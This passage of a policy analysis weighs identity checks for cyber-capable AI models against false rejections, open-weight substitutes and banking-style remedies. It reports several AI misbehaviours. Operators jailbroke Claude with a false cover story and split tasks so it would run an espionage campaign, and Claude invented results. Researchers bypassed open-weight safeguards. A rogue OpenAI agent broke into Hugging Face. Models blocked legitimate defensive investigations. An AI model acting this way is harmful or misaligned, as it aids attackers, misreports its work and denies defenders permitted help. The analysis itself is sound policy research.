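These figures allow a better estimate of the total failure rate than the 2% assumed earlier. Suppose an AI company combined Microblink's document check, Idemia's live-person test and the face matcher from Shufti, one of the five vendors that met every goal. Shufti reported rejecting up to 0.68% of genuine pairs. If the failures were unrelated, 8.4% of honest applicants would fail at least one check. If the company instead used Paravision for both the face match and the live-person test, 3.7% would fail, nearly all at the document check. These are some of the best results from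 a supervised test centre, so an ordinary vendor would probably reject more.

NIST published its own test of passive spoof detection in September 2023. It covered 82 algorithms, at least one of which stopped nearly all printed photographs and replayed videos, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among extremely accurate leaders in NIST PAD test*. Attackers now have better methods. Stephanie Schuckers, who directs a research centre on identification technology, warned in a June talk (Schuckers (2026), *Challenges in Biometrics*) that face-swapping software can animate a stolen photograph in real time. An attacker can show the result to the camera or bypass the camera and feed it straight into the data stream. The international standard for testing defences against the second kind of attack was still under development. Schuckers said spoof detection in general is "still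 not a solved problem".

### Watchlist searches

A watchlist search can flag the wrong person or rely on wrong information about the right one. A lawsuit in the United States and another in Britain documented one error of each kind.

In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused to sell to him because a credit check returned an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion, the credit-reporting company that produced the alert, had compared only first and last names. Comparing dates of birth as well would have cleared many of the people the company flagged.

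Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar false alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm that let them claim damages in federal court. A researcher wrongly flagged in a vendor's records could likewise be unable to claim damages there until an AI company acted on the flag, and might never learn that the flag was the reason for a refusal.

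The British case began in July 2014, when HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, saying only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had listed the mosque under terrorism. The mosque had been associated with the extremist preacher Abu Hamza, but new trustees had taken over in 2005. Thomson Reuters, which owned World-Check, apologised in the High Court in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. The case proves that the entry was wrong, but HSBC did not say publicly whether it had relied on the entry when it closed the account.

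World-Check had identified the mosque correctly but listed an outdated allegation against it, so better name matching would not have helped. Many banks buy the same database, so one bad entry can put a customer at risk with all of them. OpenAI uses KYC checks beyond the ID itself. It does not say which ones, but they may include a watchlist search.

### The whole process in ordinary homes

Tests of single steps miss the problems people have when they use their own phones at home. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, measured the whole process. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited 3,991 people across the United States and its territories. Each photographed their ID and took a selfie for five commercial systems in random order. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima,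 Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each system wrongly rejected them.

The researchers also calculated how far a group's rejection rate could differ from a system's average by chance alone, and treated any group outside that range as unequally served. The vendors appear under code names.

| Vendor | Genuine people rejected | Range expected by chance | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
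| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Dingo rejected more than a fifth of the people with the darkest skin tones, meaning those who chose one of the last four of the ten shades on a standard colour scale. Only 576 participants were in that group, so the ranges of rejection rates that counted as equal were wide and real differences were hard to detect. If Badger had rejected 20% of the group, 1.4 times its average, the result would still have counted as equal. The rejection rates of Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog for this group were all close to the top of their ranges.

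GSA did not tell participants whether they had passed, so nobody knew to retake a bad photograph, which probably inflated the rejection rate. But Fatima and colleagues counted only people who completed all five checks, which would have lowered the rate if those who gave up were having the most difficulty. They had also not yet separated the causes of rejection, so the results do not show how much of Marmot's 10.5% came from unreadable documents and how much from faces. That figure is far above the 1% or so in NIST's tests, which suggests that a good matching algorithm leaves most of the problem unsolved.

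### What outsiders know about Persona

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so its error rates matter more to security researchers than those of the vendors above. No one has published how often it wrongly rejects people who submit an ID and a selfie.

Persona was probably not in the GSA test. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that GSA's privacy assessment for the study named six vendors, not including Persona. Persona could have been one of the anonymous entrants in the DHS rally, but the vendors that disclosed their results, according to Biometric Update, were other companies.

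Independent laboratories have tested two parts of Persona's product. In November 2023, iBeta (2023), an American testing company, tried 1,500 times to fool Persona's live-person test on two phones, using five kinds of fake. No attempt succeeded, so the true success rate for the same kinds of fake is very likely below 0.2%.

iBeta also had genuine people use the system, about 500 times if it followed its plan in full, but it put the rate at which Persona rejected them in a report that is not public. The pass mark allowed up to 15%. The certificate is therefore consistent with Persona rejecting 1 genuine person in 100 at this step or 1 in 7. This was the second of iBeta's three levels of difficulty, in which each fake can cost up to $300. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, a list running to July 2026, includes no later test of Persona, although three other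 vendors passed the hardest level this year.

The other test, reported in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025), measured how well Persona guesses a person's age from a selfie. The Australian government funded the trial. Persona was more likely to overestimate the age of darker-skinned people. With no safety margin, it judged 28% of adults with the lightest skin to be under 18, compared with 10% of those with the darkest. It also judged 42.5% of under-16s with the darkest skin to be 16 or over, compared with 22% of those with the lightest. These gaps may not appear in identity checks, because matching a face to a passport is a different task and Paravision (2025) supplied the age technology, but they are a good reason to measure whether they do.

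Liao and DeNicola (2025), who work at Persona, give a reason for not quoting a single error rate in *Identity verification accuracy rates always require context (part 2)*. They call accuracy in real use "always an educated guess", since nobody knows for certain which users were genuine, and say it is usually lower than accuracy in tests. That is a fair objection to one universal figure, but Persona could still publish the rejection rate from iBeta's test or pay a laboratory to repeat GSA's experiment.

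### One vendor for two companies

A shared vendor makes it more likely that the same people fail at every company that uses it. Suppose Persona's software wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants at OpenAI and 5% at Anthropic. Of 100,000 honest people who applied to both, 250 would be shut out of both if the failures were unrelated, and 5,000 if the software rejected exactly the same people each time.

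The real number should be somewhere in between. A document that Persona's software cannot read will probably fail at both companies, while a blurred selfie might fail at only one. Age Assurance Technology Trial documents describe options that let each customer choose how to balance false acceptances against false rejections, so the companies can set the software differently. Different settings are one possible reason Anthropic approved a researcher whom OpenAI had refused.

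Using different vendors might not help everyone either, since someone with a worn licence could fail with all of them. GSA's data could show how often this happens, because the same 3,991 people tried all five systems, but the published results do not include the number who failed every one.

### How many honest people fail for each attacker stopped

A low error rate can produce many mistakes when nearly all applicants are lawful. Suppose 100,000 people apply to an AI company and 100 of them are malicious. A check that rejected 10% of lawful applicants, about the rate of GSA's best system, and caught 90% of malicious ones would turn away 9,990 lawful people and stop 90 malicious ones. That is 111 lawful people rejected for each malicious one stopped.

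| Assumption changed | Lawful people turned away | Malicious people stopped | Lawful people per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 90 | 111 |
| 1% of lawful applicants rejected | 999 | 90 | 11 |
| 1,000 malicious applicants | 9,900 | 900 | 11 |
| 10 malicious applicants | 9,999 | 9 | 1,111 |
| Half the malicious applicants use their own real ID | 9,990 | 45 | 222 |

An AI company has little control over how many applicants are malicious and may not know the number. Identity checks are designed to catch impostors, so a criminal who has never been caught can apply with a valid passport and a genuine selfie, and every step will correctly pass them.

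Failing the check is also weak evidence that a person is malicious. In the first row, 90 of the 10,080 people turned away are malicious, or about 1 in 112. If a second company rejected applicants because the first had refused them, nearly all of them would be honest.

### Retries and human review

Failures are usually related from one attempt to the next, so a second try helps less than it would if they were independent, in which case it would cut a 10% false rejection rate to 1%. Persona's *Why does my verification keep failing?* advises users that repeat failures generally have the same cause. Better light can fix a blurred photograph, but a torn, faded or foreign document may never scan properly. Anthropic tells its users that retaking the photograph or using another ID resolves most failures, but it gives no figures.

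Suppose 6 of every 10 lawful people who failed pass on a second attempt, leaving 3,996 turned away. Malicious applicants also get a second attempt, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the check stops 81 of them instead of 90. The company then turns away about 49 lawful people for each malicious applicant it stops, down from 111. Further attempts would eventually help malicious applicants more than lawful ones. After seven attempts, more than half of the malicious applicants would have got in, which is a good reason to limit the number.

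Human reviewers can then look at the 4,077 people who failed twice. If they approve three-quarters of the lawful ones and mistakenly approve a tenth of the malicious ones, 999 lawful people remain excluded and 73 malicious ones are stopped. That is about 14 lawful people excluded for each malicious one stopped, with no improvement in the software. At 20 minutes a case and $60 an hour, the reviews would take about 1,360 hours and cost roughly $82,000. This comes to 82 cents per applicant because the company reviews only the people who fail.

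It works only if reviewers have something new to look at, such as another document, a video call or confirmation from an employer. A reviewer who sees only the blurred photograph that defeated the software will do little better. Because 98 of every 100 cases are honest, the work is also monotonous, and reviewers may start approving everything. An appeals process that suits a few hundred security firms may not work for a mass market either. *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, an assessment by the analyst firm Forrester, predicts that Anthropic will have trouble defending the fairness of its appeals process to large numbers of users.

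The US government treats these failures as normal. Login.gov acknowledges that no system can verify everyone. It lets people show their ID at a post office and tells agencies that they must offer another route to those who still fail. OpenAI's support staff do not explain failed checks. This may be the company's choice, since Persona tells users that the company requesting verification "can see exactly why" the check failed.

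### Why security professionals may differ

No published test has measured these errors among security professionals. They may do better than GSA's participants, because most will have a good phone and a passport, and those who need access for work will retake a photograph several times. Persona can also read the chip in a passport, which avoids some of the trouble with photographing it, but neither AI company says it uses this option.

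Other features of the group could raise the failure rate. Security researchers work in many countries, but GSA's participants all used American documents. Liao and DeNicola warn that a model with 99% accuracy worldwide can still perform badly for a company whose users are concentrated in a region where the model is weak. OpenAI also considers signals from the applicant's device, so a researcher who takes precautions such as browsing through a private network, blocking tracking and working inside a virtual machine may look like a fraudster.

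The attackers will differ too. A government's hackers, or a criminal group that expects to earn millions from a ransomware attack, can spend far more than the $300 iBeta allowed for each fake and can use face-swapping software that its test did not cover. Liao and DeNicola accept that valuable services attract more sophisticated attackers and so have more false passes.

If professionals failed only 3% of the time and the check caught half of the malicious applicants, it would turn away 2,997 lawful people and stop 50 attackers, or about 60 lawful people for each attacker stopped. That is a smaller burden on honest users than in the first example, but five times as many attackers would get through.

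## What the checks prevent and what refused users can use instead

If an identity check turns away 60 lawful professionals for each attacker it stops, whether that is too many depends on how much damage the attacker would have done and whether they could have done the same damage with a different model.

### An espionage campaign with a cover story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation running on Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such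 as moving from studying a network to breaking into it.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the operators persuaded it that it was doing defensive testing by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, a method Wybitul describes. The attack lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

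A real penetration tester would have given Claude much the same explanation, so a provider can't rely on a stated purpose. The campaign is weaker evidence that identity checks would have worked, because Anthropic didn't begin its verification programme until the following April.

Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot verify much of its account. Some details are unflattering to the company's product, which makes them more believable. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

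Misuse has continued. Anthropic published another report on it in September 2026, which Malpedia, an online library of malware research, tags with more than 30 groups. That number is a poor measure of danger because a group that wrote scam emails would count the same as one that broke into a ministry.

### What a verified identity adds

Under Anthropic's current rules, a firm that wants to use Claude for penetration testing must supply evidence about itself and get separate approval for work on clients' systems. Under these rules, a reviewer could have asked the group for written permission from any of its 30 targets. The cover story might then have failed before the attack began, or at least taken much more effort to maintain. If the group had still been approved, Anthropic could have compared the group's conduct with the work it had described, as a bank compares a shop's transfers with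 its stated business.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade, because a banned user whose passport is on record would need to pass as somebody else to open another account. Identity records also help investigators link accounts. Anthropic found the group's accounts gradually over ten days, and might have found them faster if one firm had registered them all.

Identity checks may deter amateurs better than the kind of group that Anthropic caught. A criminal has good reason not to hand over a passport if the local police would act on the name, but an intelligence officer working abroad on government orders has much less to fear. Deterring amateurs is still useful, because Anthropic expects that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on the same scale.

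Verification also lets a provider loosen its limits only for approved users. But it does not prove intent, and the owner of an approved account, or someone who steals it, can still misuse it. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring approved users, which adds to the yearly cost *c* of keeping each one.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

The wider argument for restricting these models is called differential access. Its proponents want developers to decide who gets a model's cyber abilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. They would encourage everyone to use the weaker abilities, give vetted users managed access to riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. They want even the tightest restrictions to favor defenders, because a total ban would leave them exposed to attackers who used open-weight models, stole a restricted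 model or, if they worked for a government, built their own.

Proponents of differential access would choose defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much other people depend on them. These criteria help to explain why Anthropic started with organisations whose software is widely used. A developer could also refuse an honest freelancer it does not consider dangerous, because a power company's security team would do more good with the same access. Differential access does not require shutting out freelancers, though. One proposal would give many independent researchers monitored access to dual-use abilities. Under another, the developer or a government would run the strongest model and use it to test other organisations' defences.

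Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main test of the idea so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects users only after the software's maker fixes it and they install the update.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because a published fix points to the flaw it repairs. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the finished update reaches users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to find flaws therefore also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix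 and delivering it to users.

### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Epoch AI published a newer estimate on 16 October.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models released January–September 2025 | Not published | 6–10 months |
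| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, in areas such as exploitation and cryptography, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company.

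Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, into a single score called the Cyber ECI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3's score level with those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Because the two groups used different tests, the figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

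A gap in months can also hide how much ability separates two models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in July that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 that month. After a jump like April's, a model a few months behind could fail at a task instead of just taking longer.

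GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, narrowed the gap with the leading closed models. Fasano and colleagues present it as the kind of model that Glasswing members had been preparing for, arriving five months after Mythos Preview. Other evidence suggests that it had not fully caught up. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models.

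Restricted models' lead of several months over open-weight models gives defenders time to repair software, so Uren (2026) was premature in arguing, in a June newsletter, that open-weight progress had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. But the lead is too short to keep any particular ability away from attackers. On AISI's long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it discovered the espionage campaign. By June 2026, a similar group could therefore download a model that was probably better than the one used in that campaign, and Anthropic would have had no account to ban.

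The safeguards built into open-weight models would not have hindered the group much either. AISI's testers found that these safeguards rarely interfered, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI does not, and AISI's findings on earlier models point in the same direction.

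There is little evidence that these models have already caused more damage. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the dangers of open models after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, so the wave alone does not show that attackers gained.

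### Who has switched

Hugging Face has given the best-documented account of a defender turning to an open-weight model. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, its staff had to give a model large numbers of real attack commands and malicious files to analyse records of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked its own investigation.

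Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because its business is sharing models. Its co-founder Clement Delangue responded to the incident by calling for stronger unrestricted models for all defenders, "especially open ones", according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). But other defenders have described the same obstacle, including the practitioner and the newsletter writer whom Anthropic's filters blocked.

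Approval under a trusted access programme might have prevented the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. Anthropic's target for reviewing applications was two business days at the time, which is too long to wait during a break-in. Companies without a security team are the least likely to apply before they need access.

The blocks also drew political criticism. David Sacks had defended the June export controls by pointing to a jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards, but in July he complained that safeguards had "impaired defensive security" (Fortune, 2026). AI companies can evidently be blamed for refusing defenders as well as for helping attackers, though so far only blame for helping attackers has come with a threat of penalties.

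Some people switch to an older model from the same company. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code, so Krell still uses Opus 4.6. Anthropic can still monitor that work, which it could not do if Krell moved to an open-weight model.

*À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article on the French technology site Begeek, reported that security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. Nobody has published a count of how many have left. The forum users who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic are evidence of switching between rivals, but they are few and self-selected. Most of the known examples also involve people blocked by a filter, who may behave differently from people whose applications a company refused.

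At least one supplier wants these customers. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Z.ai still restricted the model briefly, giving selected security partners access first and announcing a two-week delay before releasing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

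### Why a refused researcher is better off than a person without a bank

Someone without a bank account has trouble finding a substitute because payments depend on other people's banks. An employer may pay wages only into an account, and a supplier abroad may accept only transfers. A security researcher who is refused a cyber-capable model can run another model without anyone else's cooperation, and can still use the general models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to everyone.

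The substitute may even be cheaper, whereas one money transmitter's monthly cost of moving cash rose sixfold after it lost ordinary banking services. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, on tasks that both models always solved. Running a large model privately is harder. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An ordinary laptop has far less, so many freelancers would have to rent computers or pay a hosting company.

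A refused researcher also remains months behind approved competitors. If a company refuses Ines, the freelance tester, access to its best model, she may be able to download an equally good one in six or seven months, but by then approved testers will probably have something better. If the checks also keep attackers away from the best models, Ines can test her clients' systems with roughly the tools that attackers have. But if attackers get through the checks, she will miss weaknesses that they can find.

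Substitutes reduce both the harm a check does to people like Ines and the protection it provides. If half of the lawful people a check turned away, and half of the attackers, found an open-weight model that served them just as well, both the harm and the protection would halve. The check would still leave about 60 lawful people worse off for each attacker it hindered.

The balance gets worse if attackers can switch to other models more easily than lawful users can. A tester's client may forbid putting confidential code into a particular model, a restriction criminals don't face. If 80% of the attackers found a good substitute but only half of the lawful applicants did, the check would leave 150 lawful people without one for each attacker it hindered. The provider also can't monitor people in either group once they switch, much as banks had no record of remittances that moved to cash couriers.

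If the gap between restricted models and unrestricted alternatives widened to 18 months, attackers would wait longer for each new ability and defenders would have more time to repair software. Refused researchers would also wait longer, so mistaken refusals would harm them more and companies would have a stronger reason to offer proper appeals. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, the checks would protect very little beyond the provider's own service, and it would be hard to justify turning away thousands of lawful users.

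AISI is uncertain how the gap will change. It could widen if closed models make another jump, or if a few companies such as Z.ai delay their releases for longer or stop publishing weights.

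## Remedies tried in banking and proposed for AI

Open-weight models make a refusal less damaging, but a refused researcher still works with tools months behind those of approved competitors. Governments have tried for more than a decade to stop banks from refusing lawful customers, and most proposals for AI access resemble one of those attempts. A provider keeps a customer when the margin *m* exceeds *c* + *p* × *L*, where *c* is the cost of checking and *p* × *L* is the expected loss from misuse. A remedy can help only if it changes one of those terms or stops the provider from refusing customers who are unprofitable by this measure.

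### Guidance against dropping whole categories

In October 2014, the FATF said that its anti-money-laundering standards called for banks to end customer relationships case by case, and only where they could not manage the risk. American regulators issued a similar joint statement in July 2022. Such statements are meant to lower *p*, because a bank that expects less trouble from regulators has less to fear from keeping a customer.

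American banks had already heard a similar reassurance. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes the 2014 director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. She promised civil enforcement only for "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". In GAO's survey of banks near the Mexican border, covering 2014 to 2016, most of the banks that had restricted customers still gave closer oversight as a reason. Correspondent banks also kept leaving. More might have left without the reassurance, but it did not stop the withdrawal.

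One reason is that guidance from headquarters doesn't change individual examiners' incentives. According to Just Security, examiners face consequences when a bank they supervise handles criminal money, but none when a bank drops an honest customer. Banks also alleged that some examiners openly discouraged them from keeping money transmitters, charities and foreign banks as customers.

A government could issue a similar statement urging AI companies not to shut out independent researchers. It would probably have even less effect than in banking, because no examiner visits an AI company to ask about refused applicants. OpenAI stated the principle in April that it should not centrally decide who gets to defend themselves, but it later reserved its higher tier for organisations.

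### Notice and reasons

Britain has gone beyond guidance and made binding rules. According to Linklaters' *New rules to protect against de-banking*, banks and payment firms must now give 90 days' notice before ending a customer's contract, up from two months. They must also give reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific" and tell the customer how to complain.

The rule applies only to contracts agreed on or after 28 April 2026, so it doesn't protect someone who opened an account in 2020. It doesn't help rejected applicants either. The first 90-day notice could not have run out before 27 July, so the rule is too new to have shown results.

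The exceptions may cover many account closures. HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* allows providers to skip the notice, the reasons or both where giving them would conflict with other legal duties, such as those on financial crime. Suspected financial crime was one of the most common reasons British firms gave their regulator for closing accounts.

A notice period gives a customer time to find another provider, but it hardly affects the decision to drop them. The lone researcher in the earlier example costs the provider $250 a year more than they bring in. Keeping that researcher for another 90 days would cost about $62, which is too little to change the decision. A long notice period could also make a provider choosier about whom it accepts, since it could not quickly drop a customer it had accepted by mistake.

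Reasons are more valuable, because a customer who knows what went wrong may be able to fix it. American banks have often withheld them for fear of illegally revealing that they had filed a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), five American agencies clarified the rules in a joint statement in September 2026. A bank may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud, and may discuss the underlying transactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the report.

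AI companies face no such secrecy law, so they could give reasons now. The best argument against doing so is that attackers can also learn from an explanation, but how much they learn depends on what it contains. An attacker learns almost nothing from "We could not read your document", but an impostor who is told "your company's website is only a week old" knows exactly what to fix. Companies could therefore explain failed document checks in full and give only a general category of reason for decisions about trust.

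Giving a suspected attacker 90 days' notice would be reckless, because they could do a great deal of damage in that time. The notice period would suit members who lose access because a subscription lapsed, a requirement changed or the company made an error. The OpenAI members who lost access without warning in August could have used the time to verify again.

### A right to a basic account

The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives people legally resident in the EU a right to a basic payment account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. EU countries had to apply it from September 2016. A bank has ten business days to open the account or refuse, and may charge only a reasonable fee. It can still refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering law.

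The directive makes banks accept customers whose *m* is too small to cover *c*. Its money-laundering exception still lets them consider *p*. The directive also limits *L*, because a basic account need not include an overdraft or other credit.

The exception is also the directive's weak point. In January 2022, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, reported that banks were still refusing lawful customers, including asylum seekers without conventional identity papers. The directive covers only consumers, so it does not help money transmitters or charities. Its overall impact is hard to measure because it took effect across the EU at about the same time and some countries already had a similar right.

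France has one of the older remedies for the problem of every bank refusing the same customer. A person or business that has been refused an account can ask the central bank, which designates a bank that must open one.

The closest AI equivalent of a basic bank account is the general model that anyone can use without an identity check. A right to use that model would add little, because people already have access to it. A more useful right would guarantee entry-level cyber access to anyone who met published conditions, with a designated provider for people whom every company had refused. But a basic bank account leaves out the riskiest services, and the riskier abilities are the ones a penetration tester wants. An AI company could also escape the duty by withdrawing entry-level cyber access from everyone, whereas a bank can't easily stop offering current accounts.

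### Lighter supervision and safe harbours

Treasury's 2023 De-risking Strategy changed the government's position by accepting that bank examinations could contribute to de-risking. It proposed better training for examiners, a review of how consistently they worked, and a rule requiring banks' programmes to be based on risk. Treasury also considered regulating some money transmitters directly to give banks more confidence in them.

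FinCEN (2026) proposed such a rule in April to replace a 2024 draft that banks had criticised as an extra burden. The proposal separates designing a compliance programme from carrying it out. Once a bank had a properly designed programme, only a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out would justify a major enforcement or supervisory action. Bank regulators acting under FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views. FinCEN hopes this flexibility will discourage banks from "declining to provide financial services to entire categories of customers".

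The rule would lower the part of *p* that depends on regulators, but perhaps not for the customers who need it most. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out that the threshold for punishing a badly designed programme would not change. Under the proposal, a bank that doesn't update its programme after a significant change in its risks may count as having a badly designed one. Starting to serve money transmitters could be such a change, so the new protection might be weakest for banks that take on these customers, as FinCEN wants.

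Under the proposal, banks would also direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. This makes sense as policing, but it lowers *c* for customers who already have accounts and could raise it for transmitters. The FATF's changes of February 2025 have a similar limit. The FATF now asks countries to make controls proportionate to risk and to encourage simpler checks where risk is low, but banks class most of the customers they drop as high risk.

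More oversight by FinCEN might not reduce penalties, either. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* notes that FinCEN concluded only two money-laundering enforcement actions in 2025, while other authorities concluded about 35. If FinCEN hears about every proposed action, it may add penalties of its own. Penalties for deliberate violations are still large. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Act.

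The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and the April rule was still a proposal in late October, so nobody can measure its effect on customers. Under a smaller change in force since February, banks no longer have to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opens another account. In November, FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). Repeated checks can make a profitable customer unprofitable, so requiring fewer of them is a sensible way to reduce *c*. However, the same proposal would state explicitly that banks can ask for more information about owners, which could raise *c* again.

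An AI company could benefit more from a safe harbour, a rule that protects it from liability if it has taken specified precautions. Supporters of differential access have suggested one for developers that give vetted researchers access to dual-use capabilities, along with legal protection for the researchers. The safe harbour would reduce *L*, and in the earlier example a low enough cap on *L* was enough to keep the lone researcher's account.

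Victims would bear the losses under a safe harbour, since a hospital attacked by an approved user might have nobody to sue. A company that was protected from liability once it had completed a checklist would also have less reason to look for anything that wasn't on the list. FinCEN worries about "paper programs" of this kind in banks. A safe harbour that required continued monitoring would be harder to satisfy on paper, but qualifying would cost more.

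### Humanitarian exemptions and shared risk

In December 2022, the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its asset freezes. The US Treasury then issued general licences that allow activities such as humanitarian relief and peacebuilding without individual permission. When a licence covers a payment, *L* no longer includes the threat of a sanctions penalty.

Just Security expected the licences to help charities make their case to banks but not to be enough to secure accounts, because sanctions are not the main cause of de-risking. Rice and von Peter's study of correspondent banks supports this, as years under American sanctions did not predict which countries lost correspondents. A bank must also still establish that a payment is really for food, so *c* remains.

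The equivalent for AI would be a standing exemption in any future export order. It could cover allied governments' testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and companies responding to an attack. A list of named institutes would be easy to check. Incident response is harder to verify because an attacker can claim to be investigating a breach, so that part of the exemption would have to depend on evidence such as a report to a national cyber agency.

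Just Security argues that the government should take on some of the risk when nearly every bank refuses the same customers. It suggests sending aid money through embassies, giving banks written assurance that they won't face action over a particular payment, and setting precise compliance rules that banks can safely follow. The United States has taken on such risk in exceptional cases. It once routed money through the Federal Reserve to support nuclear diplomacy with North Korea, and it set up a Swiss channel for humanitarian trade that Just Security calls "ill-fated".

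For AI, a public insurance fund could pay losses above a set amount when a properly vetted user misused a model. Like a safe harbour, it would cap *L* for the company, but victims would still receive compensation. A serious objection is that taxpayers would pay for the mistakes of profitable companies. Limiting the fund to small customers and financing it with a levy on AI companies would partly answer this. I don't know of any country that has tried such a fund.

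### Sharing the cost of checks

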